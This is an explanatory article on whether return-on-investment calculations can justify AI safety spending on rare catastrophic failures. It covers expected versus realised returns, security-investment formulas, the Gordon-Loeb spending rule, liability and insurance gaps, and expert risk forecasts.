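# Return on Investment as a Measure of AI Safety Spending on Rare and Catastrophic Risks

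## What a return ratio measures when the benefit is a loss that never happens

Return on investment (ROI) is a financial ratio equal to the benefits of a purchase minus its cost, divided by its cost, and is usually stated as a percentage. Companies use it to choose between projects. Companies, governments and charitable funders also use it to justify spending on AI safety, meaning testing, monitoring, human oversight and research intended to make AI failures less likely or less harmful. The benefit of this spending is a loss that does not happen, and for the worst AI failures that loss would be rare, enormous and perhaps without precedent.

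ROI is simple to calculate for an ordinary purchase. *The ROI of AI Ethics* (2025), from the think tank The Digital Economist, describes a company that spends $50,000 on project-management software and gains $70,000 in extra revenue over the year. The ROI is $20,000 divided by $50,000, which is 0.4, or 40%. The benefit-cost ratio is benefits divided by cost, here 1.4, and is always one more than the ROI. Net benefit is benefits minus cost, here $20,000. Civil servants who follow *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on judging public spending, calculate both the net benefit and the benefit-cost ratio after discounting future sums to their present value.

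A figure published as ROI may be a different ratio. The Digital Economist proposes calculating "ethical AI ROI" by adding up financial, indirect and strategic value and dividing by total investment. Because this formula never subtracts the cost, it gives a benefit-cost ratio written as a percentage. The software above would score 140%, and a project that only recovered its cost would score 100%, although its ROI is zero.

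### Replacing earnings with avoided losses

In *Security ROI* (2008), the technologist Bruce Schneier objected to using the term "return on investment" for security, which he wrote is "about loss prevention, not about earnings". He granted that saving a dollar helps a company's accounts as much as earning one, so a firm should still compare what a security measure costs with what it saves.

When the benefit is a loss that never happens, analysts use the avoided loss in place of earnings. They first calculate the expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. In Schneier's example, a shop has a 10% yearly chance of a robbery that would cost it $10,000, so its expected loss is $1,000 a year. A measure that cuts the chance to 6% lowers the expected loss to $600. The avoided loss is $400 a year, and the shop should pay no more than that for the measure.

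The European cybersecurity agency, in ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), turned the same reasoning into a formula:

$$\text{ROI} = \frac{\text{expected loss} \times \text{share of it prevented} - \text{cost}}{\text{cost}}$$

In ENISA's worked example, a company suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each, an expected loss of €75,000. Anti-virus software costing €25,000 a year should block 80% of the attacks, which avoids €60,000 in losses and gives an ROI of 140%. ENISA warns that the result rests on estimates and that users can easily manipulate it. But the company can check the saving against its repair bills, which should fall if one attack gets through next year instead of five. The same formula can be applied to a failure that has never happened, but there are no earlier repair bills to compare against.

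### A $20 million safeguard

Suppose an AI developer faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that would do $50 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance, to 1 in 2,000. (The numbers are invented, and round for convenience.) Without the safeguard the expected loss is $50 million a year and with it $25 million, so the avoided loss is $25 million. In millions of dollars:

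$$\text{ROI} = \frac{(0.001 - 0.0005) \times 50{,}000 - 20}{20} = \frac{25 - 20}{20} = 25\%$$

The benefit-cost ratio is 1.25 and the net benefit $5 million a year. On paper this looks like a decent, unexciting investment. But 25% is the expected return, an average over everything that might happen, and no actual year ever returns 25%. The realised return, meaning what the money turns out to have bought in a given year, takes only two values. Assuming that the safeguard never causes a failure itself, the years divide like this:

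| What happens in the year | Share of years | What an observer sees | Loss averted | Realised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure was on the way | 99.9% | No failure | Nothing | −100% |
| The safeguard stops a failure | 0.05% | No failure | $50 billion | +249,900% |
| A failure happens despite the safeguard | 0.05% | A failure | Nothing | −100% |

In 99.95% of years the safeguard averts nothing, so the whole $20 million is lost and the return is −100%. In the remaining 0.05% the return is about 250,000%. Weighted by their probabilities, these returns contribute −99.95 and 124.95 percentage points, which add up to the expected return of 25%.

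The difficulty is in the third column. A year in which the safeguard saves $50 billion looks the same as a year in which it does nothing, unless someone observes it stopping the failure. The probability of ten years without a failure is 99.5% with the safeguard and 99.0% without it, so a decade without a failure is almost no evidence that the safeguard works. Over a century the probabilities are 95% and 90%, which is still weak evidence. On average the safeguard stops one failure every 2,000 years, and over that time the developer spends $40 billion to avert a $50 billion loss. There is a 37% chance that it stops no failures in that period.

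One of Schneier's readers recalled a line by Dennis Hoffman, then a vice president at the security company RSA: "The day before a breach, the ROI is zero." Hoffman added that the day after, it is infinite. This is probably a fair description of how people judge security spending in budget meetings, but the arithmetic is slightly off, because money that averted nothing has an ROI of −100%, not zero.

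### Mistaking one kind of return for the other

People who confuse expected with realised returns can err in either direction. After a disaster, they may treat what happened as what was likely to happen. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, do this with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Their formula for expected loss multiplies the chance that a system fails, the chance that a failure causes harm, and the average size of the harm. They set the chance of harm at 0.9 and its size at $500 million, enter the actual $440 million loss as the expected loss, and conclude that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. On that basis, they find that oversight costing $1–5 million a year has a "dramatically positive expected ROI".

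But $440 million is a single outcome, while the formula gives an average over all deployments, including those that go well. If one deployment in 1,000 fails, the same formula gives an expected loss of $450,000, and a $440 million disaster is still possible. Srivastava and Sah suppose that better oversight would cut the chance of a failure turning into harm from 0.9 to 0.15. At their 98% failure rate, that avoids about $368 million per deployment. At 1 in 1,000, it avoids about $375,000, and a firm making one such deployment a year would lose money on the oversight. Knight Capital may well have needed more oversight, but we can't tell from the size of its loss, which doesn't show how often such losses occur.

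People can also make the opposite mistake and undervalue preparedness in years without disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US election returns with disaster spending and found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Yet they estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage, a benefit-cost ratio of 15 and an ROI of 1,400%. Federal spending has also favored relief, which received 97% of disaster spending from 1985 to 2010, while preparedness received 3%, according to research described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021). The researchers attribute opposition to preparedness to missing information and misconceptions about its advantages, not to a lack of experience with disasters.

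That diagnosis is fairly encouraging for floods and storms. They recur, so analysts can estimate the $15 from records and tell voters. No such record exists for a $50 billion AI failure, so analysts know as little as the public does.

### How far the figure moves

Small probabilities also make the ratio unstable. If the cost stays at $20 million and the damage at $50 billion, but the risk falls by 0.5 in 10,000 instead of the assumed 5 in 10,000, the avoided loss drops to $2.5 million and the ROI to −87.5%. If the reduction is ten times larger than assumed, which requires a higher starting risk (say, a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200), the avoided loss is $250 million and the ROI is 1,150%. A tenfold error in one direction or the other can therefore make the safeguard a near-total waste or one of the best investments the developer could make. The safeguard breaks even at a reduction of 4 in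 10,000, and no plausible amount of observation could distinguish that from 5 in 10,000.

Estimates for rare catastrophic events can easily be off by a factor of ten or more. Schneier imagines the manager of a chlorine plant who must budget against a terrorist attack. The damage might be $100 million or $10 billion, and the yearly odds might be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Depending on the guesses, the manager can justify spending anything from $10 to $100,000 a year. Schneier advises distrusting such calculations when they come from anyone with something to sell, and otherwise treating them as a rough guide.

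### Why an average can guide a single choice

The 25% can still matter even though no year resembles it. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a doctor's appointment, which may catch a disease early or waste money. Most check-ups find nothing, but going can still be sensible because the decision depends on what might happen and how likely it is at the time of choosing.

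One argument for using expected value is that returns average out in the long run. A government that paid for 2,000 safeguards like the one above, against 2,000 unrelated risks, would spend $40 billion a year and stop about ten failures a decade. Over the decades, its realised return would settle near 25%, although nearly every safeguard would look useless on its own. This argument depends on there being many risks that do not all strike together, so it gives little support for using expected value to judge spending against a catastrophe that could happen only once.

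Expected utility theory applies even to a choice made only once. A person using it weights the utility of each outcome, meaning how good or bad it is, by its probability and chooses the act with the highest total. Utility need not be proportional to money, so a $50 billion loss that destroys a company can count for more than fifty times as much as a $1 billion loss that the company survives. A rule against paying for safeguards that will most likely prevent nothing would also rule out smoke alarms.

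### Inputs, money and the ratio itself

Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on its rivals, lists four challenges to it: imprecise probabilities, goods with no common measure, infinite or unbounded value, and aversion to risk. All four are relevant to AI safety spending, where a return figure raises three questions that are easy to confuse.

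The inputs to a return ratio may be hard to know. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model of companies that build on a shared language model, and it assumes how the chance of accidents depends on the amount of data used for safety training. A developer with a real safeguard has to find out how much it changes that chance. Loss estimates can vary widely even for familiar harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes an estimate of the yearly liability for copyright violations by AI systems that uses a loss per case of roughly $300 to $3 million. The same paper reports a more basic objection from the researcher Dobbe, who argues that engineers' methods for calculating risk suit parts that break at random but may not suit AI systems, whose failures emerge from complex interactions between people and technology.

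Better probabilities would not settle whether money can express the harm. Srivastava and Sah write that "equivalent logic" applies when the harm is to lives or civil liberties, but calculating a percentage return then requires a price for both. The UK government tells its officials to put a money value on effects where they can, but says they generally cannot do so for effects on national security. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of roughly $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, guesses that the stakes of advanced AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Replacing the $50 billion above with $1 quadrillion raises the safeguard's ROI from 25% to about 2.5 million percent, with no change in what the safeguard does.

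Even if the probabilities were exact and the harm had an agreed price, a ratio could still be a poor summary. In its guidance on *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to emphasise net benefits over ratios, because a ratio does not show how large the gain is. The average used to calculate the ratio can also be unreliable, since for some kinds of loss a few rare extremes make up most of it. Averaging also removes the spread of outcomes. A safeguard that will most likely never stop anything in its developer's lifetime can have the same 25% ROI as a project that costs $20 million and brings in $25 million every year without fail.

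## How companies calculate the return on AI risk management

Companies usually calculate the return on AI risk management with a method from information security, where managers have long had to justify budgets for preventing viruses, thefts and data leaks. ENISA uses this method in its anti-virus example, in which a company suffers five attacks a year, each costing €15,000.

### From one incident to a yearly loss

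Security managers call the cost of one incident the single loss expectancy, and the number of incidents they expect in a year the annual rate of occurrence. Multiplying the two gives the annualised loss expectancy (ALE), which was €75,000 in the anti-virus example. The return on security investment (ROSI) is an ROI that counts the fall in ALE as the benefit.

The loss per incident depends heavily on what a company counts. In ENISA's example of a stolen laptop, one organisation may put the loss at €2,000, roughly the value of the machine. Another may put it at €100,000, because the laptop held sensitive information and the theft would hurt its image, contracts and competitive position. Suppose each loses four laptops a year and can spend €20,000 on encryption that halves the damage. The first has an annual loss expectancy (ALE) of €8,000 and an ROI of −80%, while the second has an ALE of €400,000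 and an ROI of 900%. ENISA accepts both ways of counting, provided that an organisation is consistent when it compares losses.

Costs are easier to estimate than benefits, but analysts can still get them wrong. Strada and Cimato (2025), in *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, study spending on information about attackers. This information doesn't stop attacks by itself. It only helps firewalls and security analysts work better, so Strada and Cimato add the cost of staff, training and changes to those other defences to the price of the information. Much AI oversight is similar. A tool that flags odd behaviour doesn't prevent harm unless someone is paid to review the flags and has the authority to shut the system down.

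ENISA recommends that a company estimate its rate of incidents from its own records rather than a vendor's study. If attackers have knocked a website offline six times in five years, the rate is 1.2 a year. Outside data are scarce because companies are reluctant to reveal their incidents, so analysts fall back on industry surveys and expert judgement.

The method suits losses that are frequent and moderate. If a company has five incidents a year, five years of records contain about 25, which is typically enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Because the company survives each incident, it ends up paying close to the average over time.

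None of this holds for rare events, because a company that has never had such an incident has no records to resolve disagreements about its cost or probability. So the budget depends on guesses, as in Schneier's chlorine plant example.

Practitioners know about some of these limits. In *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction*, a guide for security managers, Stogner and Voicu (2026) reserve ROSI for small decisions, such as projects that pay for themselves within one to two years. For longer projects, they recommend discounting future costs and benefits, and they warn that safeguards become less effective as threats change. A safeguard that stops one failure every 2,000 years is far outside the range for which they recommend the simple ratio.

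### Adding reputation and future options

Preventing losses is only part of what companies hope to get from AI ethics programmes. Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues (2023), in *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, propose a framework that they call the Holistic Return on Ethics. The authors, from the University of Notre Dame and IBM, distinguish three routes by which spending can pay off:

- **Direct returns** are extra revenue, avoided costs such as fines and legal fees, and cheaper capital. A company that removes bias from its systems might, for example, win customers whom it had previously put off.
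- **Reputation** covers the trust of customers, employees and the public. Companies can track it through surveys or customer behaviour, but it reaches the accounts only later and indirectly.
- **Capabilities** are skills and tools that a company may use in future. The authors treat them as real options, meaning small investments that give a company the right, but no obligation, to do something larger later. A team that learns to audit one AI system can audit the next one more cheaply, or help the company enter a market that requires audits.

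Treating safety spending as an option is useful because it captures benefits that an analyst would miss by counting only this year's avoided losses. For example, a developer that pays for monitoring research now may be able to respond quickly if a new danger appears. But the value of the option depends on how likely the danger is, so the analyst still needs a probability that is missing.

The paper's worked example of a direct return leaves out the probability of a fine. A company with $100 million in revenue pays $1 million for a platform to manage AI risks. Under the draft EU AI Act of the time, it could face a fine of up to 6% of revenue, or $6 million, in the following year. Discounted by 10%, the avoided fine is worth $5.4 million today, which gives an ROI of 440%. This assumes the company would certainly receive the maximum fine without the platform and certainly avoid it with the platform.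 If the platform instead removed a 10% chance of the fine, the avoided loss would be worth $540,000 and the ROI would be −46%. To break even, the platform would have to lower the chance of the fine by about 19 percentage points.

The Digital Economist goes further and counts eight kinds of value. Three are direct (risk mitigation, operational efficiency and revenue), three are indirect (trust, brand and the ability to attract talent), and two are strategic (innovation and market leadership). Some of these overlap. Customers' trust is valuable to a company mainly because they keep buying, so adding trust to revenue can count the same sale twice.

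The longer list also makes the total less informative about safety. Suppose a $1 million programme brings in $1.5 million in efficiency and brand value and has no effect on the risk of an accident. Its ROI is 50%, so it may well be a good purchase, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell that the programme did nothing to reduce the risk.

### What EY's survey measured

Companies without their own loss records can use surveys. The accounting and consulting firm EY published one of the best-known in October 2025. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, 99% of the companies surveyed reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% had lost more than $1 million. EY put the average loss, "conservatively", at $4.4 million per affected company, or about $4.3 billion across the sample.

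*Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (Insurance Journal, 2025) describes an EY survey of 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI. They worked in 21 countries for companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue. In August and September 2025, EY asked them which AI risks had harmed their companies and how much money the companies had lost. The most commonly reported risks were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Nearly every company had suffered some harm, which is less surprising given how broadly the survey defined it. The losses are executives' estimates, and even for the smallest company in the sample they amount to less than half a percent of a year's revenue.

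An analyst can't put the $4.4 million straight into the ALE formula, because it is a total per company, not a cost per incident or per year. The effect of safeguards is even harder to estimate. EY found that companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles had experienced 30% fewer risks, but this doesn't show that the principles saved 30% of $4.4 million, or about $1.3 million. A company may have both principles and fewer problems because it is better managed, and 30% fewer kinds of risk need not mean 30% less money lost. EY also sells advice on AI governance, so Schneier's warning about people with something to sell applies to its figures.

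The survey's most important omission is rare, very large losses, which a sample of its size can easily miss. Suppose that 1 company in 10,000 suffers an AI failure costing $50 billion. Those failures would add $5 million per company to the true average, which is more than the entire average EY measured. Yet a random sample of 975 companies would have a 91% chance of containing no such case, and a company destroyed by the failure could not respond to the survey. The average also excludes harm to customers or bystanders unless the company had to pay for it.

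### The 37% rule

ROSI measures the return on one safeguard at a given price. To decide how much to spend in total, many security managers use a rule of thumb from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). The paper showed that, for two broad classes of mathematical curves relating spending to risk, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

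A simple curve shows where the figure comes from. Call the expected loss without protection *vL*, where *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds and *L* the loss at stake. Suppose that each extra dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains, so that after spending *z* dollars the expected loss is $vL\,e^{-kz}$. The number *k* measures how productive the spending is. The firm wants to minimise the sum of its spending and its remaining expected loss:

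$$z + vL\,e^{-kz}$$

It should stop when the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Solving for that point, and dividing by the expected loss, gives:

$$\frac{z^*}{vL} = \frac{\ln(k\,vL)}{k\,vL}$$

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/e when $k\,vL$ equals e. The optimal budget soon falls to zero as spending becomes less productive than that, and a smaller budget is enough if spending is more productive. With an expected loss of $10 million, the firm should spend at most $3.68 million. Spending that amount avoids $6.32 million in losses, an ROI of 72%.

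The result depends on several assumptions. The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model faces one threat in one period and cannot change how often attackers try. Its spending smoothly reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, with diminishing returns, but never removes the risk completely. The firm is also risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. Gordon and Loeb therefore limit the size of the loss and write that the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. They explain that decision makers facing a loss that large would rather pay its expected value than run the risk.

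Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was a limit for every curve that meets their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed in 2006 that it is not. He considered threats that a firm can eliminate entirely for a fixed sum *b*, with the risk falling in proportion to $(1 - z/b)^k$ as spending rises. (Here *k* sets the shape of the curve.) For these curves the best budget can reach the following share of the expected loss:

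$$\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{k-1}$$

When *k* is close to 2, the share is close to 50%. If a firm has an expected loss of $10 million and could remove the threat completely for $10 million, it should spend about $5 million. Willemson then bent the curve slightly so that the risk never reaches zero, which satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions without lowering the share. If he also dropped one technical requirement about smoothness, *k* could approach 1 and the share could approach 100%. Strada and Cimato point out that the only limit implied by the general assumptions is that a firm should spend less than its whole expected loss.

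Other assumptions also change the figure. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker choose how much to invest as well, and the defender's best budget is then generally much higher than Gordon and Loeb's. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that deploys AI systems and defends them against breaches. Its formula implies a lower maximum for spending on defence, a quarter of the loss that defence could remove. The percentage therefore depends on the curve that the modeller chose, and Willemson saw no reason to believe that Gordon and Loeb's two curves describe any real threat.

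ENISA reported this dispute in 2012, but Stogner and Voicu write in 2026 that spending more than about a third of the potential loss is almost never rational "no matter the assumptions". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, October 2026) applies the rule to AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as placing orders or moving money. It concludes that the whole budget for human review, automatic cut-offs and record-keeping should not exceed a third of the expected harm from an agent's actions, and that an organisation spending more is "over-insuring". That discussion does not mention Willemson's counterexamples.

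One of their own examples breaks the rule. It models how many of an agent's actions a person should check, assuming that mistakes spread through unchecked actions. For an agent of medium risk, where the harm from an unchecked action is initially 80% of the cost of checking it, they find that people should check about 92% of actions. If a check costs $1, the best budget is about $0.92 per action, or 46% of the $2.00 in expected harm per action without checking. The share is this high because checking every action removes all the harm at a finite cost, much as in Willemson's curves. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the quantities in their model for a real agent.

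The rule is therefore weak for catastrophic failures. Its inventors excluded such losses, and the percentage applies to an expected loss that nobody knows and that could be infinite if rare extremes dominate the average.

### Whose losses the company counts

All these methods count the losses of whoever makes the calculation. Suppose a firm worth $40 billion could cause an accident that does $2 trillion of harm, and a safeguard costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 10,000. If the accident happened, the shareholders would lose $40 billion and other people would bear nearly all the rest.

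| | Firm's own losses | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $40 billion | $2 trillion |
| Avoided loss per year | $4 million | $200 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 0.04 | 2 |
| ROI | −96% | 100% |
| Cut in yearly risk needed to break even | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20,000 |

Both columns use the same safeguard, probabilities and formula. A finance director could reject the safeguard and an economist could recommend it without either making an arithmetic error. When economists such as Jones estimate how much society should spend, they count losses across the whole population, which a company's ROI leaves out.

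The firm's column stops at $40 billion because of limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose what they have invested in a company but do not owe its debts. If a court orders the firm to pay $2 trillion, the firm goes bankrupt and most victims receive little. People or firms that cannot pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it, even if the law holds them fully responsible. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a name the legal scholar Steven Shavell gave it in 1986.

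The problem is worse for safeguards that make an accident smaller. A containment system that reduced an accident's damage from $2 trillion to $200 billion would save the rest of the world $1.8 trillion, but the shareholders would lose their $40 billion either way. The firm would count no avoided loss, so it would calculate an ROI of −100% whatever the system cost.

A firm can also spend nothing on defence if its own loss from a breach is small enough. In the model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a firm's spending on AI-specific defence depends on its loss from a breach multiplied by the capability of its AI. If this product is 1 or less on the model's scale, the firm spends nothing. Above 1, it spends 1 less than the square root of the product for each unit of AI deployed. For example, a firm that bears a fiftieth of the harm and has a product of 0.9 would spend nothing. With all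 the harm included, the product would be 45, and the formula would give society's spending as about 5.7 units per unit of AI.

The gap between a company's ROI and society's varies with how much the company has to lose. A company worth more than $2 trillion could in principle pay for the whole accident, so its ROI might come close to society's 100%. Smaller developers have much less to lose. But even a rich company counts only the harm it is made to pay for, and victims may be unable to prove who caused their losses. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended the Gordon-Loeb model and examined legal cases to estimate how far courts make firms bear the harm they do to others. Managers may also care about strangers' lives for their own sake. That concern would give them a reason to buy the safeguard, but the company's ROI would not include it.

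### What insurers will cover

Liability insurance could narrow the gap, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge less to a firm that makes them less likely. But the discount reflects only losses within the policy's limit. For lower premiums alone to repay the $100 million safeguard, the firm would need $1 trillion of cover, far more than any insurer sells to one company. With that much cover, cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 would lower expected claims by $100 million a year.

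Some insurers have been trying to exclude AI risks from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. A company whose policy contains such a clause bears more of its own AI losses, so it has more reason to prevent moderate accidents. The exclusion adds little reason to prevent an accident whose damages far exceed what the company could pay, and it leaves the victims with no insurer to claim from.

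Other insurers cover narrower failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, launched a policy for companies facing claims because an AI tool performed worse than expected. To price such a policy, an insurer needs to know how well the tool normally performs. It can measure this for a customer-service chatbot by tracking the error rate over thousands of conversations, but estimating the risk of a kind of failure that has never occurred is much harder.

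### When the supplier does not pay for accidents

Private incentives can also fall short when accidents are small enough for everyone to survive them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy of the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but not the provider, which gains from safety only because a safer model can earn higher fees.

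The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. Tsoy's formulas imply, for example, that the models of five competing firms would end up with about 53% more safety data than would maximise industry profit. This assumes that the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents.

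The provider may instead invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. If it has the same bargaining power as each firm and charges by subscription, it keeps half the gain from a safer model. If its data also lose some of their value when firms apply the model to their own tasks (an assumed transfer exponent of 0.5), it invests about a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain collectively by paying it to invest more, but they don't because each bargains separately. As long as the firms add training of their own, they make up the shortfall and accidents do not increase, but each firm pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

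Tsoy finds that enforced minimum safety standards raise investment, though very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use its model. His accident curve has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's, and he too explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. His analysis covers lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data increase. This exclusion matters most for his encouraging results, in which travel agencies compete on safety because accidents visibly cost them money. In almost every year, a firm that lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 has the same costs as a rival that does nothing, plus the price of the safeguard.

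### Whether ordinary losses can pay for protection against rare ones

Defenders of these calculations can accept most of this and still recommend them. They argue that a safety team needs a budget before it can reduce any risk, and that finance departments give budgets to projects with a return. Once the company has paid for monitoring, testing and an incident team to deal with everyday failures, the same people and tools also help against rarer ones.

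Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. Bevilacqua and colleagues cite research in which people from several sectors struggled to justify the time and cost of ethical design without a clear return. Strada and Cimato cite a survey in which 71% of security professionals had difficulty measuring the ROI of their threat intelligence, and they warn that programmes without a convincing case may lose funding to others whose benefits are easier to measure. These findings show that spending is harder to justify without an ROI figure, but they don't measure how much a budget grows once someone produces one.

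The second part depends on how far the safeguards against small and very large accidents overlap. In EY's survey, 85% of respondents were introducing continuous monitoring of AI agents and 80% a procedure for escalating unexpected behaviour, either of which could plausibly help to stop both kinds of accident. But the losses that respondents reported most often came from regulatory non-compliance, missed sustainability targets and biased outputs. Fixing these calls for legal checks, energy savings and better data, most of which would do little against a system that was out of its operators' control.

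A choice between two safeguards shows the effect of poor overlap. The firm is again worth $40 billion and could cause $2 trillion of harm. Each safeguard costs $10 million a year. The first is a compliance tool that avoids $12 million a year in fines and complaints but does nothing about the large accident. The second is a team that tests for dangerous behaviour, which avoids $6 million a year in ordinary losses and cuts the yearly chance of the large accident by 1 in 100,000.

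The compliance tool has an ROI of 20%. For the testing team, the firm counts $6 million in avoided ordinary losses plus $400,000 for the lower chance that the firm itself is destroyed, which gives an ROI of −36%. If the firm counted everyone's losses, the lower chance of the accident would be worth $20 million instead of $400,000, and the team's ROI would be 160%. A firm that funds whatever has a positive return will buy the tool and turn down the team. If the team avoided $10 million in ordinary losses, the firm would hire it, and the public would get the extra protection free.

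Defenders of return on investment are right about safeguards that already pay for themselves by preventing everyday failures, and it is sensible for a safety team to make that case where it can. The argument fails for safeguards that are mostly useful for preventing a disaster. It may even harm those safeguards, because a company used to requiring a return on every safety project will find it easier to refuse projects when nobody can show a return.

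## Estimating the chance of an unprecedented failure and how far spending lowers it

The $20 million safeguard in the opening example returns 25% because the example assumes that it lowers the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A real developer would have to estimate both probabilities with no past failures to count.

### Why counting failures does not work

A clean record still carries some information, and statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how much. If *n* years pass without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. The rule comes from asking how high the risk *p* could be before a clean record became a 1-in-20 surprise:

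$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer would need about 3,000 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a failure would show only that it is below about 26%. AI developers replace their models long before ten years are up, and a new model may fail in ways the old one could not.

Running many copies of an AI model at once helps less in estimating the chance of a rare failure than running independent systems would. Airlines can add up the flying hours of thousands of engines because a fault in one engine usually leaves the others running. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so 3,000 copies running for a year may be closer to one trial than to 3,000.

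The safeguard's effect is even harder to measure. Suppose researchers compared developers with and without it, using the usual standards for a trial (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). To distinguish an annual failure chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, they would need to observe about 68 failures in total, which would take some 45,000 years of operation in each group. At $50 billion each, those failures would cause $3.4 trillion in damage.

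### Asking experts instead

Analysts who have no past failures to count usually ask experts for estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should assess AI risk, defends this practice by noting that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986, had no large trials to draw on either. Cost-benefit analysis often depends on contested expert probabilities, and the paper argues that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. This is a good reason to ask experts, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate enough to support a percentage return.

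One way to collect such judgements is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy.

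The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carry on as they are. The two highest estimates were for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). These figures are averages of opinions that differed sharply, most of all about the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that their panellists have no track record as forecasters. The 24 figures also can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several of the risks.

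The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared forecasts by experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons with forecasts by "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead. The experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to the organisers' *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The 169 participants debated for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

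The participants' accuracy on short-term questions gives little reason to believe one group over the other about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% to AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts 8.6%. The experts were closer on that question, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38, and people's accuracy had no clear connection with their views on long-term risk.

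The form of the question can matter even more than the choice of group. When a survey connected with the tournament asked members of the public for odds (such as 1 in 10,000) instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of the institute's staff guessed that the effect was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters.

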